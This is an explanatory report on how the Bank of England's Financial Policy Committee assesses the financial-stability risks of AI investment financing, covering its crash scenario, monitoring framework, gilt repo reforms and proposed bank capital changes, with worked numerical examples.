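Suppose a British manufacturer borrows £100 million at 6%, of which 4.5 points are the government bond yield and 1.5 points are its spread. If investors have bought so many hyperscaler bonds that they want less of other companies' debt, the manufacturer's spread might rise to 1.75 points, which would cost it an extra £250,000 a year. Economists call this *crowding out*. If the world's demand for money to invest grows faster than its savings, government bond yields rise too. An increase of half a point would cost the company another £500,000 a year, and would also affect governments and people with mortgages.

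In July the Bank found little evidence of crowding out. Credit spreads were low, and companies had sold about as many investment-grade bonds in sterling and euros as in earlier years. Dollar issuance was well above average because of the hyperscalers, but other companies' borrowing terms did not seem to have worsened.

By November the Bank of England was more concerned about interest rates in general, and said that AI companies' need for money may be helping to push up real interest rates around the world. This is consistent with the July finding, because spreads can stay low while the underlying rate rises for everyone, and that added cost would not show up in a study of spreads alone.

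The evidence for the November statement, which is hedged with "may", is fairly weak. Yields were rising for several other reasons. In the UK, the Bank mainly blamed higher expected policy rates, which it linked to energy prices and resilient growth. In France, political and fiscal uncertainty mattered more. AI investment supports growth, so it could also have raised expected policy rates indirectly, but the Bank's summary gives no estimate of AI's share of the increase.

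Higher interest rates are already affecting households. 信報財經新聞 reports the Bank's estimate that about 6.5 million UK households could see their monthly mortgage payments rise over the next three years, by a median of £100. For about a million of them that last refinanced before rates began to rise in 2022, the median increase over the next year is about £200. AI investment can explain only part of these increases, perhaps a small part.

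If AI companies stopped building, they would need less capital and this pressure on interest rates would ease. Other companies might not benefit, because frightened lenders would probably demand higher spreads.

### The Bank staff scenario

For the July report, Bank of England staff estimated what a collapse in AI valuations would do to the UK economy. In their scenario, investors decide AI will be less productive and profitable than they had thought. The shock starts in the United States, where share prices fall by 45% over six quarters. Credit spreads on corporate debt rise by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens for a long time. UK output ends up 2.2 percentage points lower.

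A 45% fall in the index would be severe. The S&P 500 fell by about 49% after the dot-com bubble, but over two and a half years. A 45% fall would also have to extend well beyond AI shares. If AI companies are half the index and other shares do not move, AI shares would have to lose 90% of their value to bring the index down by 45%. A fall of 60% in AI shares and 30% in the rest would have the same effect.

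The staff estimated how much of the lost UK output came through shares and how much through credit spreads.

| Route | Part of the effect | UK output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher credit spreads | About 50% | 1.1 percentage points |
| Lower share prices | About 36% | 0.8 percentage points |
| Other effects | About 14% | 0.3 percentage points |

The UK produces roughly £3 trillion of goods and services a year, so 2.2% is about £66 billion, or more than £900 per person.

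Credit spreads matter more than share prices in these results. If spreads rose by 3.5 percentage points, a company that had to refinance £20 million would pay an extra £700,000 a year. It might cancel a new factory or cut jobs to cover the extra interest. Lower share prices have a more gradual effect, by making savers feel poorer and making it harder for companies to raise money from shareholders. The other effects probably include weaker trade, since a weaker dollar makes British goods more expensive for American customers.

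### How the scenario compares with the 2025 bank stress test

The Bank says the economic damage in the AI scenario is within what UK banks faced in their 2025 stress test and in an earlier exercise in 2024. The 2025 test was much harsher on the UK economy, with output falling by 5%, unemployment rising to 8.5%, house prices falling by 28% and the Bank's interest rate reaching 8%. The banks' highest-quality capital fell by 3.5 percentage points in that test, and every bank passed.

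If capital losses were proportional to the fall in output, the banks would lose about 1.5 percentage points of capital in the AI scenario. They would not be exactly proportional, because losses depend on which borrowers and markets are affected. Most UK bank lending is to households, and banks would lose more on those loans in a recession with higher unemployment and much lower house prices than they would from a fall in US shares. But losses on hedge funds or data centres could be larger in an AI crash than the fall in output suggests.

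The comparison is good evidence that UK banks could survive an AI crash of the size the staff described. Business Recorder's *UK banks can handle financial unrest amid AI fears* quotes the Bank's conclusion that the banks could keep supporting growth even in conditions "materially worse than expected". But they passed with the capital they had at the time, and when the Bank published the results, it also lowered its estimate of how much capital they need. Banks that respond by holding less capital will have less to absorb losses in the next crisis, though they might also lend more.

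### What the scenario leaves out

The main weakness in the reassurance is that the US and UK government bond markets kept working throughout the scenario, even though government debt rose relative to output. The Bank acknowledged that the damage to financial stability could have been greater if these markets had come under pressure.

If the gilt market broke down, investors would lose the refuge they used in November 2026. Gilt yields also affect mortgage rates and British companies' borrowing costs, so a jump in yields would push up borrowing costs on top of the 3.5-point rise in spreads. In 2022, forced sales by funds that manage pension schemes' interest-rate risk pushed gilt yields up so fast that the Bank had to buy gilts. These funds have since become more resilient, and the gilt market has coped well with the shocks of 2026.

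An AI crash could put pressure on government bonds in a way that an ordinary recession might not. Investors expect AI to raise growth, which would make government debts easier to bear. Suppose a government owes 100% of its country's annual output, pays 4% interest and otherwise balances its budget. Its debt stays at 100% of output if the economy grows by 4% a year in cash terms, but rises by about one percentage point a year if growth is only 3%. Investors who lost faith in AI might therefore sell the bonds of heavily indebted governments as well as AI shares.

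A crash in share prices could also lower borrowing costs, because investors often respond by buying government bonds and central banks may cut interest rates to support the economy. Central banks would have less room to cut if energy prices were keeping inflation high, as they were in November.

The damage also depends on how fast prices fall. A steady 45% fall over six quarters is about 9.5% a quarter, which would give most funds time to sell shares and find cash. A 20% fall in a few days could cause more forced selling, even though it would be less than half as deep. The published results give the effect on the economy over the whole period, so they show little about how markets would cope with the worst week.

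The scenario is also several months old, since the July report used data up to 25 June 2026, before much of this year's AI borrowing. By November the Bank estimated that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion, and said that links across the financial system were deepening. Government bond yields were near their highest for almost two decades in several advanced economies. The additional AI debt makes a large rise in spreads more plausible after a fall in shares, and more lenders would now lose money directly. It doesn't necessarily make the staff's estimate too low, because the 3.5-point rise in spreads was one of their assumptions.

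In July the Bank judged that a fall in share prices on its own was unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. Events in November support that view for a moderate fall. The Bank is more worried about several problems happening at once, such as a fall in AI shares while hedge funds are cutting their bond holdings and private credit funds are limiting withdrawals.

### How the estimate compares with the IMF's

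In its *World Economic Outlook Update* of January 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that a moderate correction in AI share prices, combined with tighter financial conditions, would lower global growth by 0.4 percentage points. The Bank staff's estimate of 2.2 points is for a larger shock, and it measures the effect on the level of UK output, whereas the IMF's measures the effect on global growth.

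In both estimates, the damage comes from lower share prices and more expensive or scarcer credit. The IMF made its estimate before the rapid borrowing of 2026, so credit may matter more now.

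## What the Financial Policy Committee proposed

The FPC has responded to AI financing mainly by monitoring the market and asking firms to examine their own exposures. The Bank of England's July 2026 list of policies in force includes no limit on lending to AI companies, and press accounts of the November report do not mention one. The FPC's more concrete plans cover banks' capital and the market for loans secured against gilts. It began that work for reasons unrelated to AI, but the results would affect how much damage an AI crash did in the UK.

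### Decisions, proposals and requests

The FPC can give the PRA or the FCA a *direction*, which they must carry out. It can also make a *recommendation*, and they must then either follow it or explain publicly why they have not. The committee can also urge firms to act, as it has over AI, and leave supervisors to follow up. In June 2026 it had two recommendations outstanding, one to limit large mortgages and one for the Pensions Regulator to take financial stability into account in its work.

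| Purpose | Measure | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI financing | Monitor AI investment and adoption | Decision | Announced in July 2026 |
| AI financing | Look for hidden and linked exposures | Request to firms | Made in July 2026 |
| Non-bank finance | Minimum margins and more central clearing for loans against gilts | Ideas under discussion | Bank still weighing costs and benefits in July 2026 |
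| Non-bank finance | Larger cash reserves at money market funds | FCA reform | FCA set out its plans in June 2026 |
| Non-bank finance | Emergency loans to insurers and pension funds | Decision by the Bank | Open for applications since January 2025 |
| Bank capital | Keep the countercyclical buffer at 2% | Decision | In force |
| Bank capital | Change the leverage ratio | Proposal | Announced in July 2026, subject to consultation |
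| Bank capital | Lower requirements for UK lending | Proposal | Consultation due in the first half of 2027 |

The FPC could restrain some AI lending by directing the PRA to raise banks' capital requirements for loans to other financial firms, including private credit funds. This would be poorly targeted, because it would also raise costs for funds that lend to ordinary British companies, while US developers could still borrow from US banks.

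### The AI monitoring framework

The table lists the four factors that the FPC said in July it would watch, with examples of evidence that could be useful for each. The Bank plans to track the factors using technological developments, adoption surveys, labour market developments and financial data.

| Factor | Useful evidence | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to build | Grid connections, chip deliveries, opening dates | Data centres open late, so rent starts late |
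| Finance | Bond sales, credit spreads, dates when loans fall due | Borrowers cannot replace maturing loans |
| Capabilities | Tests of which tasks AI completes reliably | Customers do not trust AI with valuable work |
| Adoption | Business surveys, spending on AI | Data centres open before enough customers pay |

Each factor affects how the Bank should interpret the others. A jump in bond sales is less worrying if businesses are also spending much more on AI. Better models usually help adoption, but an efficient model like DeepSeek's could hurt the owners of data centres.

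The July chapter gives no level of debt, credit spreads or adoption at which the FPC would act. A fixed trigger could become outdated in such a fast-changing industry. But without one, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the FPC is responding too slowly.

The Bank also told its staff to include AI in their regular assessments of large financial firms, markets and services to the economy. This could be more useful than a separate AI report, because a supervisor who already examines a bank's property loans can ask which depend on data centres. The framework excludes AI's wider effects on jobs and the economy, which are left to other work at the Bank.

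In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance and called for stress tests designed around AI. By October the Bank was considering such a test.

In November the FPC added new estimates of the hyperscalers' borrowing and commitments, and warned that financial links were deepening. According to a CFi.CN article on the November report, the Bank also made the financial system's resilience to worsening sentiment about AI a regulatory priority. Firms can therefore expect more questions, but the priority does not limit what they may lend.

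### What firms should look for

The FPC wants firms to understand how large, concentrated and interconnected their exposures are. In July the Bank also asked firms to keep up with new links between asset prices that their risk models and stress tests may miss.

Suppose a bank lends £100 million to a power company and £100 million to a data centre. Each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting in a year, and the bank would lose 60% of a loan that defaulted.

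| | Defaults are unrelated | Both default together |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | £6 million | £6 million |
| Chance of losing £120 million | 1 in 400 | 1 in 20 |

If the power company sells most of its electricity to the data centre, the second column may be more accurate. A bank that looks only at its average loss would not notice the difference. It would also hold too little capital for the bad year if it assumed the defaults were unrelated.

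Past prices may be a poor guide to these links, because many of the businesses were not connected until recently. The Bank gave technology companies and utilities as an example. It also pointed to early 2026, when advances in AI made investors doubt whether some software companies' business models would last. A lender could therefore lose money on software companies if AI succeeds and on data centres if it disappoints.

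The Bank was more specific about significant risk transfers, in which investors agree to cover losses on a bank's loans. It said banks must consider limiting their use of these deals, spreading out expiry dates and finding a wider range of investors. Banks must also make realistic assumptions in their stress tests about whether an investor who has given only a guarantee could pay. The PRA can enforce this by refusing to let a bank hold less capital.

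Firms will find the broader request harder to meet, because many of the contracts they would need to see are private. The Bank is publishing more data on total positions in some markets so that firms can compare their exposures with everyone else's. That should help more in the gilt market, where the Bank collects detailed transaction data, than in private credit, where the data have large gaps.

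### Reforms to borrowing against gilts

Hedge funds that lose money on AI shares may sell gilts to raise cash. The Bank wants to make the gilt repo market, where many of these funds borrow, less likely to fail in a crisis. The funds' net borrowing there fell sharply in the spring of 2026 but had climbed back to about £85 billion by late June.

At its December 2025 press conference, the Bank of England (2025) described a minimum *haircut* and central clearing, two main ideas from a discussion paper it had published that summer.

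A haircut is the difference between a bond's value and the amount a fund can borrow against it. With a 2% haircut, a fund can borrow £98 million against £100 million of gilts and must find the other £2 million itself. Lenders often require no haircut, so a fund can borrow the full value of its gilts. If gilt prices then fall and the fund cannot repay, the lender loses money at once.

A minimum haircut would also reduce the sales needed to raise cash. If a fund had to find £16 million after its AI shares fell, and could get it only by selling gilts and repaying the loans against them, a larger haircut would let it sell fewer gilts because it would keep more cash from each sale.

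| Fund's own share of its gilts | Gilts it must sell |
|---|---|
| 2% | £800 million |
| 4% | £400 million |
| 5% | £320 million |

A minimum would also make lenders less likely to raise haircuts suddenly in a crisis. In the Bank's first system-wide exploratory scenario, which covered gilt repo and other markets, banks responded to the hypothetical stress by increasing haircuts and lending for shorter periods. A fund that had borrowed the full value of £1 billion of gilts would need £20 million immediately if its lender introduced a 2% haircut. If the fund had been subject to a 2% minimum, it would already have provided that money.

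The drawback of a minimum haircut is that hedge funds would profit less from borrowing against gilts. These funds help other investors to trade in normal times, and some bought gilts while others were selling in the spring of 2026. If the haircut drove many of them away, the government might have to pay slightly higher interest to sell its bonds.

Under central clearing, the borrower and the lender each deal with a clearing house, which collects security from both and takes over if one fails. This lets a dealer offset some of its loans. For example, a dealer that borrows £10 billion from money market funds and lends it to hedge funds may have to hold capital against the full £10 billion. If the clearing house is on the other side of both sets of loans and they end on the same day, the dealer may be able to count only the difference between them. It would then need less capital to keep lending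 in a crisis.

But a clearing house can demand more security just when cash is scarce. In March 2020, the security that UK clearing houses held against possible losses rose by about 31%, to £58 billion. Daily payments to cover falls in the value of traders' positions were five times as high as in the previous two months. Central clearing would make one fund's failure less likely to harm its lenders, but funds would still need enough cash to meet these demands.

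The Bank has not settled on either reform. It published a response to feedback on its discussion paper in 2026, and in July it was still examining the costs and benefits. It was considering changes that would allow more central clearing, as well as more careful risk management for loans outside a clearing house. At the July press conference, the Bank said the FPC was focused on making this market more resilient.

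### Protection for other non-bank lenders

Money market funds hold cash for companies and investors, who can withdraw it quickly. The funds lend heavily in the gilt repo market, and their record lending helped keep that market working in the spring of 2026. But if investors withdrew too much at once from sterling funds, which hold about £300 billion, the funds would have less to lend. In June the FCA said it expected the funds to keep more assets they can quickly turn into cash.

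The Bank can also lend directly to insurers, pension funds and the funds that manage pension schemes' interest-rate risk. If a severe shortage of cash threatened the gilt market, it would offer them short-term loans against gilts so that they could get cash without selling. The scheme does not cover hedge funds, although their sales could start the disruption, so the Bank would have to help by keeping other investors from selling at the same time.

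The Bank is still gathering evidence on private credit through its private markets exercise. When the Bank announced the exercise, Michael Moore, chief executive of the British Private Equity and Venture Capital Association, said in The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending* that private capital had shown "its resilience through different economic cycles" over more than 40 years. The Bank thinks private markets have grown so much in the past decade that their ability to withstand a severe downturn remains largely untested. Companies get much more of their finance from private credit now than in 2008, so the industry's long record offers only limited reassurance.

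### What the bank capital review would change

The FPC completed a review of UK banks' capital requirements in November 2026. It proposed lowering the Tier 1 requirement for major UK banks by about half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets in normal times, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). *Tier 1 capital* is mostly shareholders' money, plus certain bonds that can absorb losses. *Risk-weighted assets* count risky loans more heavily than safe ones, so £100 of mortgages might count as £20 and a £100 company loan as £100.

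The cut would bring requirements to about 13%, the benchmark that the FPC adopted in December 2025, down from 14%. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published that month, gave three reasons for the lower benchmark: banks' assets had become less risky on average, some banks had become less important to the system, and regulators had improved how they measured risk.

Now Finance's *【英倫銀行】擬降資本要求 額外釋放1750億英鎊* (2026) reports that the November proposals would cut capital requirements by 60 basis points for the largest UK-focused banks and by 30 basis points for major UK banks as a whole. Earlier plans to change the leverage ratio account for the rest of the half-point reduction.

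UK-focused banks would gain most because several of their capital requirements depend on how much they lend in the UK. One covers the risk of concentrating loans in one country, and another is the countercyclical buffer, which all banks must hold against their UK lending. The FPC would keep the buffer at 2%, and the PRA would consider lowering the minimum requirement for UK lending to offset the buffer. CFi.CN's *英央行降低资本要求释放1750亿贷款 银行股大涨* (2026) reports that recent stress tests had not shown UK-focused banks to be more vulnerable to economic cycles.

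This would change the kind of capital that banks hold as well as the amount. A bank must always meet its minimum requirement, but the FPC can release the countercyclical buffer in a crisis. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, all in the UK, and a countercyclical buffer of £2 billion. If the FPC cut the buffer to zero, the bank could lose £2 billion without having to reduce its lending to meet its minimum requirement.

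### The leverage ratio

The *leverage ratio* compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, without adjusting for risk. It protects against a bank or regulator misjudging how safe an asset is. It matters most to banks with many low-risk assets, such as mortgages and loans against gilts. In July it was the tighter constraint for three of the seven large UK banks, according to FStech's *Bank of England plans to ease bank capital requirements*.

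The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026), published with the July report, set out the proposed changes. The table applies them to a hypothetical bank that is important to the UK financial system and lends only in the UK. Its systemic buffer, which large banks hold because their failure would do more harm, is 2% of risk-weighted assets. The table's figures are percentages of total exposures.

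| Requirement | Current | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| New general buffer | 0 | 0.25 |
| Systemic buffer | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Countercyclical buffer | 0.70 | 0 |
| Total | 4.65 | 4.25 |

If the bank had £500 billion of exposures, it would need £21.25 billion of capital instead of £23.25 billion. But in a crisis regulators could release £6.25 billion of it, made up of the general and systemic buffers. At present they can release only the countercyclical part, which is £3.5 billion.

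A global bank might gain much less. With the same systemic buffer but half its lending in countries with no countercyclical buffer, its requirement would fall only from 4.30% to 4.25%. Across large UK banks, the Bank expects a reduction of about 0.2 percentage points after also taking its stress tests into account. That reduction is measured as a share of total exposures, so it cannot be added to the November figures, which are shares of risk-weighted assets.

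FStech reports that some FPC members worried the changes could increase risks in financial markets. A lower leverage requirement makes it cheaper for some banks to lend to hedge funds against gilts, which may help the market in a crisis but could encourage more borrowing beforehand. The FPC therefore decided to study the effect on markets alongside its work on gilt repo. A minimum haircut could limit hedge funds' borrowing even if banks could lend them more.

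### The £175 billion of lending capacity

The Bank estimates that its reforms could let major UK banks lend another £175 billion, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026). Now Finance links the figure to the combined half-point reduction, which includes the leverage changes.

The figure is many times the capital involved because, at a 13% requirement, £1 billion of capital supports about £7.7 billion of risk-weighted assets. That could be £7.7 billion of company loans that count in full or about £38 billion of mortgages that count at 20%. The amount of extra lending therefore depends on which customers the banks choose.

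Banks could also pay the money to shareholders, and investors may expect some to do so. CFi.CN reports that shares in large UK banks rose by about 3% after the announcement. In July the Bank found no sign that banks were restricting lending to protect their capital. If banks already had enough capital for the loans they wanted to make, a lower requirement might lead to much less than £175 billion of new lending.

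### The argument over easing capital

The Bank is proposing to lower capital requirements while warning that several risks are rising at once. Norman (2026) noted the same contrast in July in *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning*. Banks that pay out capital in 2027 cannot easily replace it if AI borrowers default a year later, because raising money from shareholders is hardest after large losses.

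Some economists dispute that capital requirements stop banks from lending. In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig pointed out that capital is a way to pay for loans, not cash that a bank must lock away. They argued that banks should fund 20% to 30% of their total assets with shareholders' money. On their view, the proposed requirements are far too low, whatever happens to AI.

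The banking industry wants looser rules. City AM's *Bank of England warns of rising global threat* cites a claim by UK Finance, which represents banks, that the rules had led the industry to build up as much as £54 billion of extra capital. Bailey called the December 2025 cut in the benchmark a "sensible reflection of conditions".

The Bank replies that banks have passed severe stress tests and should be able to use their buffers to absorb losses. Banks that fear the consequences of using a buffer may cut lending in a recession instead, which makes the recession worse. A somewhat smaller requirement that regulators can release might therefore help the economy more than a larger one that banks are afraid to use.

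According to Morningstar, the FPC also warned that much lower requirements would put financial stability and growth at risk, because banks that made losses would lose the market's confidence more quickly.

The proposals are unlikely to leave UK banks dangerously exposed to AI. Banks that lend mainly in the UK would get the largest reductions. Some global banks, which are more likely to finance US technology companies and hedge funds, would gain less. A half-point reduction is also small compared with the 3.5 percentage points of capital that banks lost in the 2025 stress test. The changes still require consultation, so the FPC could reconsider if conditions worsened.

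The objection is stronger when applied to the countercyclical buffer. The FPC describes 2% as a neutral setting, although it has said repeatedly that linked vulnerabilities are more likely to cause losses. Banks normally get a year to comply with an increase, so the FPC would have to raise the buffer well before a crisis. A higher buffer would also make British mortgages and business loans more expensive while having little effect on data-centre lending in the United States.

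### UK growth and data centres

The FPC's second aim, after financial stability, is to support the government's economic policy. The Chancellor's annual letter to the committee, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025), placed financial services at the centre of the government's plans for growth and said that sustainable growth needs "a platform of stability".

Data centres affect both aims. In July the Bank said the UK had the largest pipeline of planned data centres in Europe. Building them would add to investment, and AI could later make businesses more productive. A growing economy makes it easier for households, companies and the government to repay their debts, so the FPC expects some benefit to financial stability.

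A pipeline is a list of projects that developers hope to build, some of which may never open. Investors had told the Bank that money was available for UK projects. If so, a shortage of finance may not be the main obstacle. Developers also need grid connections and workers, and the FPC has no direct control over either.

The FPC has more influence over the rules that affect long-term investors. In July it said that it was looking for obstacles to long-term investment in productivity, would support removing them, and would report on progress in November. Life insurers and pension funds are obvious sources of this investment.

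Removing an obstacle to this investment could increase an exposure that the FPC has asked firms to monitor. A British pension fund that finances a data centre in Wales may depend on rent from a US hyperscaler whose bonds it may already hold. The risk is smaller if the project has plenty of equity and its loans do not fall due before it can repay them.

### The limits of UK powers

UK authorities can regulate a British lender more easily than the American company that borrows from it. The table shows how far their powers reach in four cases.

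| Deal | What UK authorities can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| A UK insurer buys Meta's bonds | Set the insurer's capital requirements | Limit Meta's total borrowing |
| A UK bank lends to a US private credit fund | Examine the loan and require capital against it | Control the fund's other loans |
| A Cayman Islands hedge fund borrows against gilts through a London dealer | Regulate the dealer and parts of the market | Supervise the whole fund |
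| A US fund lends American savers' money to a Texas data centre | Watch for effects on the UK | Intervene in the loan |

Even the countercyclical buffer depends on where the borrower is. A UK bank applies the UK rate to loans to British companies and the US rate, which has historically been zero, to loans to US companies.

Most of the few hedge funds that dominate borrowing against gilts are managed from the United States. Bank staff found that hedge funds from offshore financial centres, particularly those linked to the Cayman Islands, had a higher and more variable risk of default than other non-bank firms active in UK markets. UK dealers can demand more security from such a fund, but they may not know how much it has borrowed elsewhere.

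The authorities have similar gaps in their information. A fund that a London firm manages but has set up abroad may have to report its derivatives to UK regulators. It may not have to report its repo borrowing, because the separate UK rules for repo apply according to where the fund is based. The Bank can learn about some of this borrowing from UK dealers, but not about everything the fund owes.

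Strict UK rules could also move business abroad. If London dealers had to demand a 5% haircut and foreign dealers did not, funds might borrow from the foreign dealers instead. The gilt market would still suffer if those funds had to sell, and UK supervisors would know less about their positions.

The FPC therefore relies partly on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of central banks, regulators and finance ministries that Bailey chairs. In 2025 the FSB recommended ways for authorities to measure and limit non-bank leverage, and the FPC supports implementing them. In May 2026 the FSB proposed mapping the private credit industry and filling gaps in the data. The FSB's recommendations are not legally binding, so they could restrain American funds only if US authorities adopted them.
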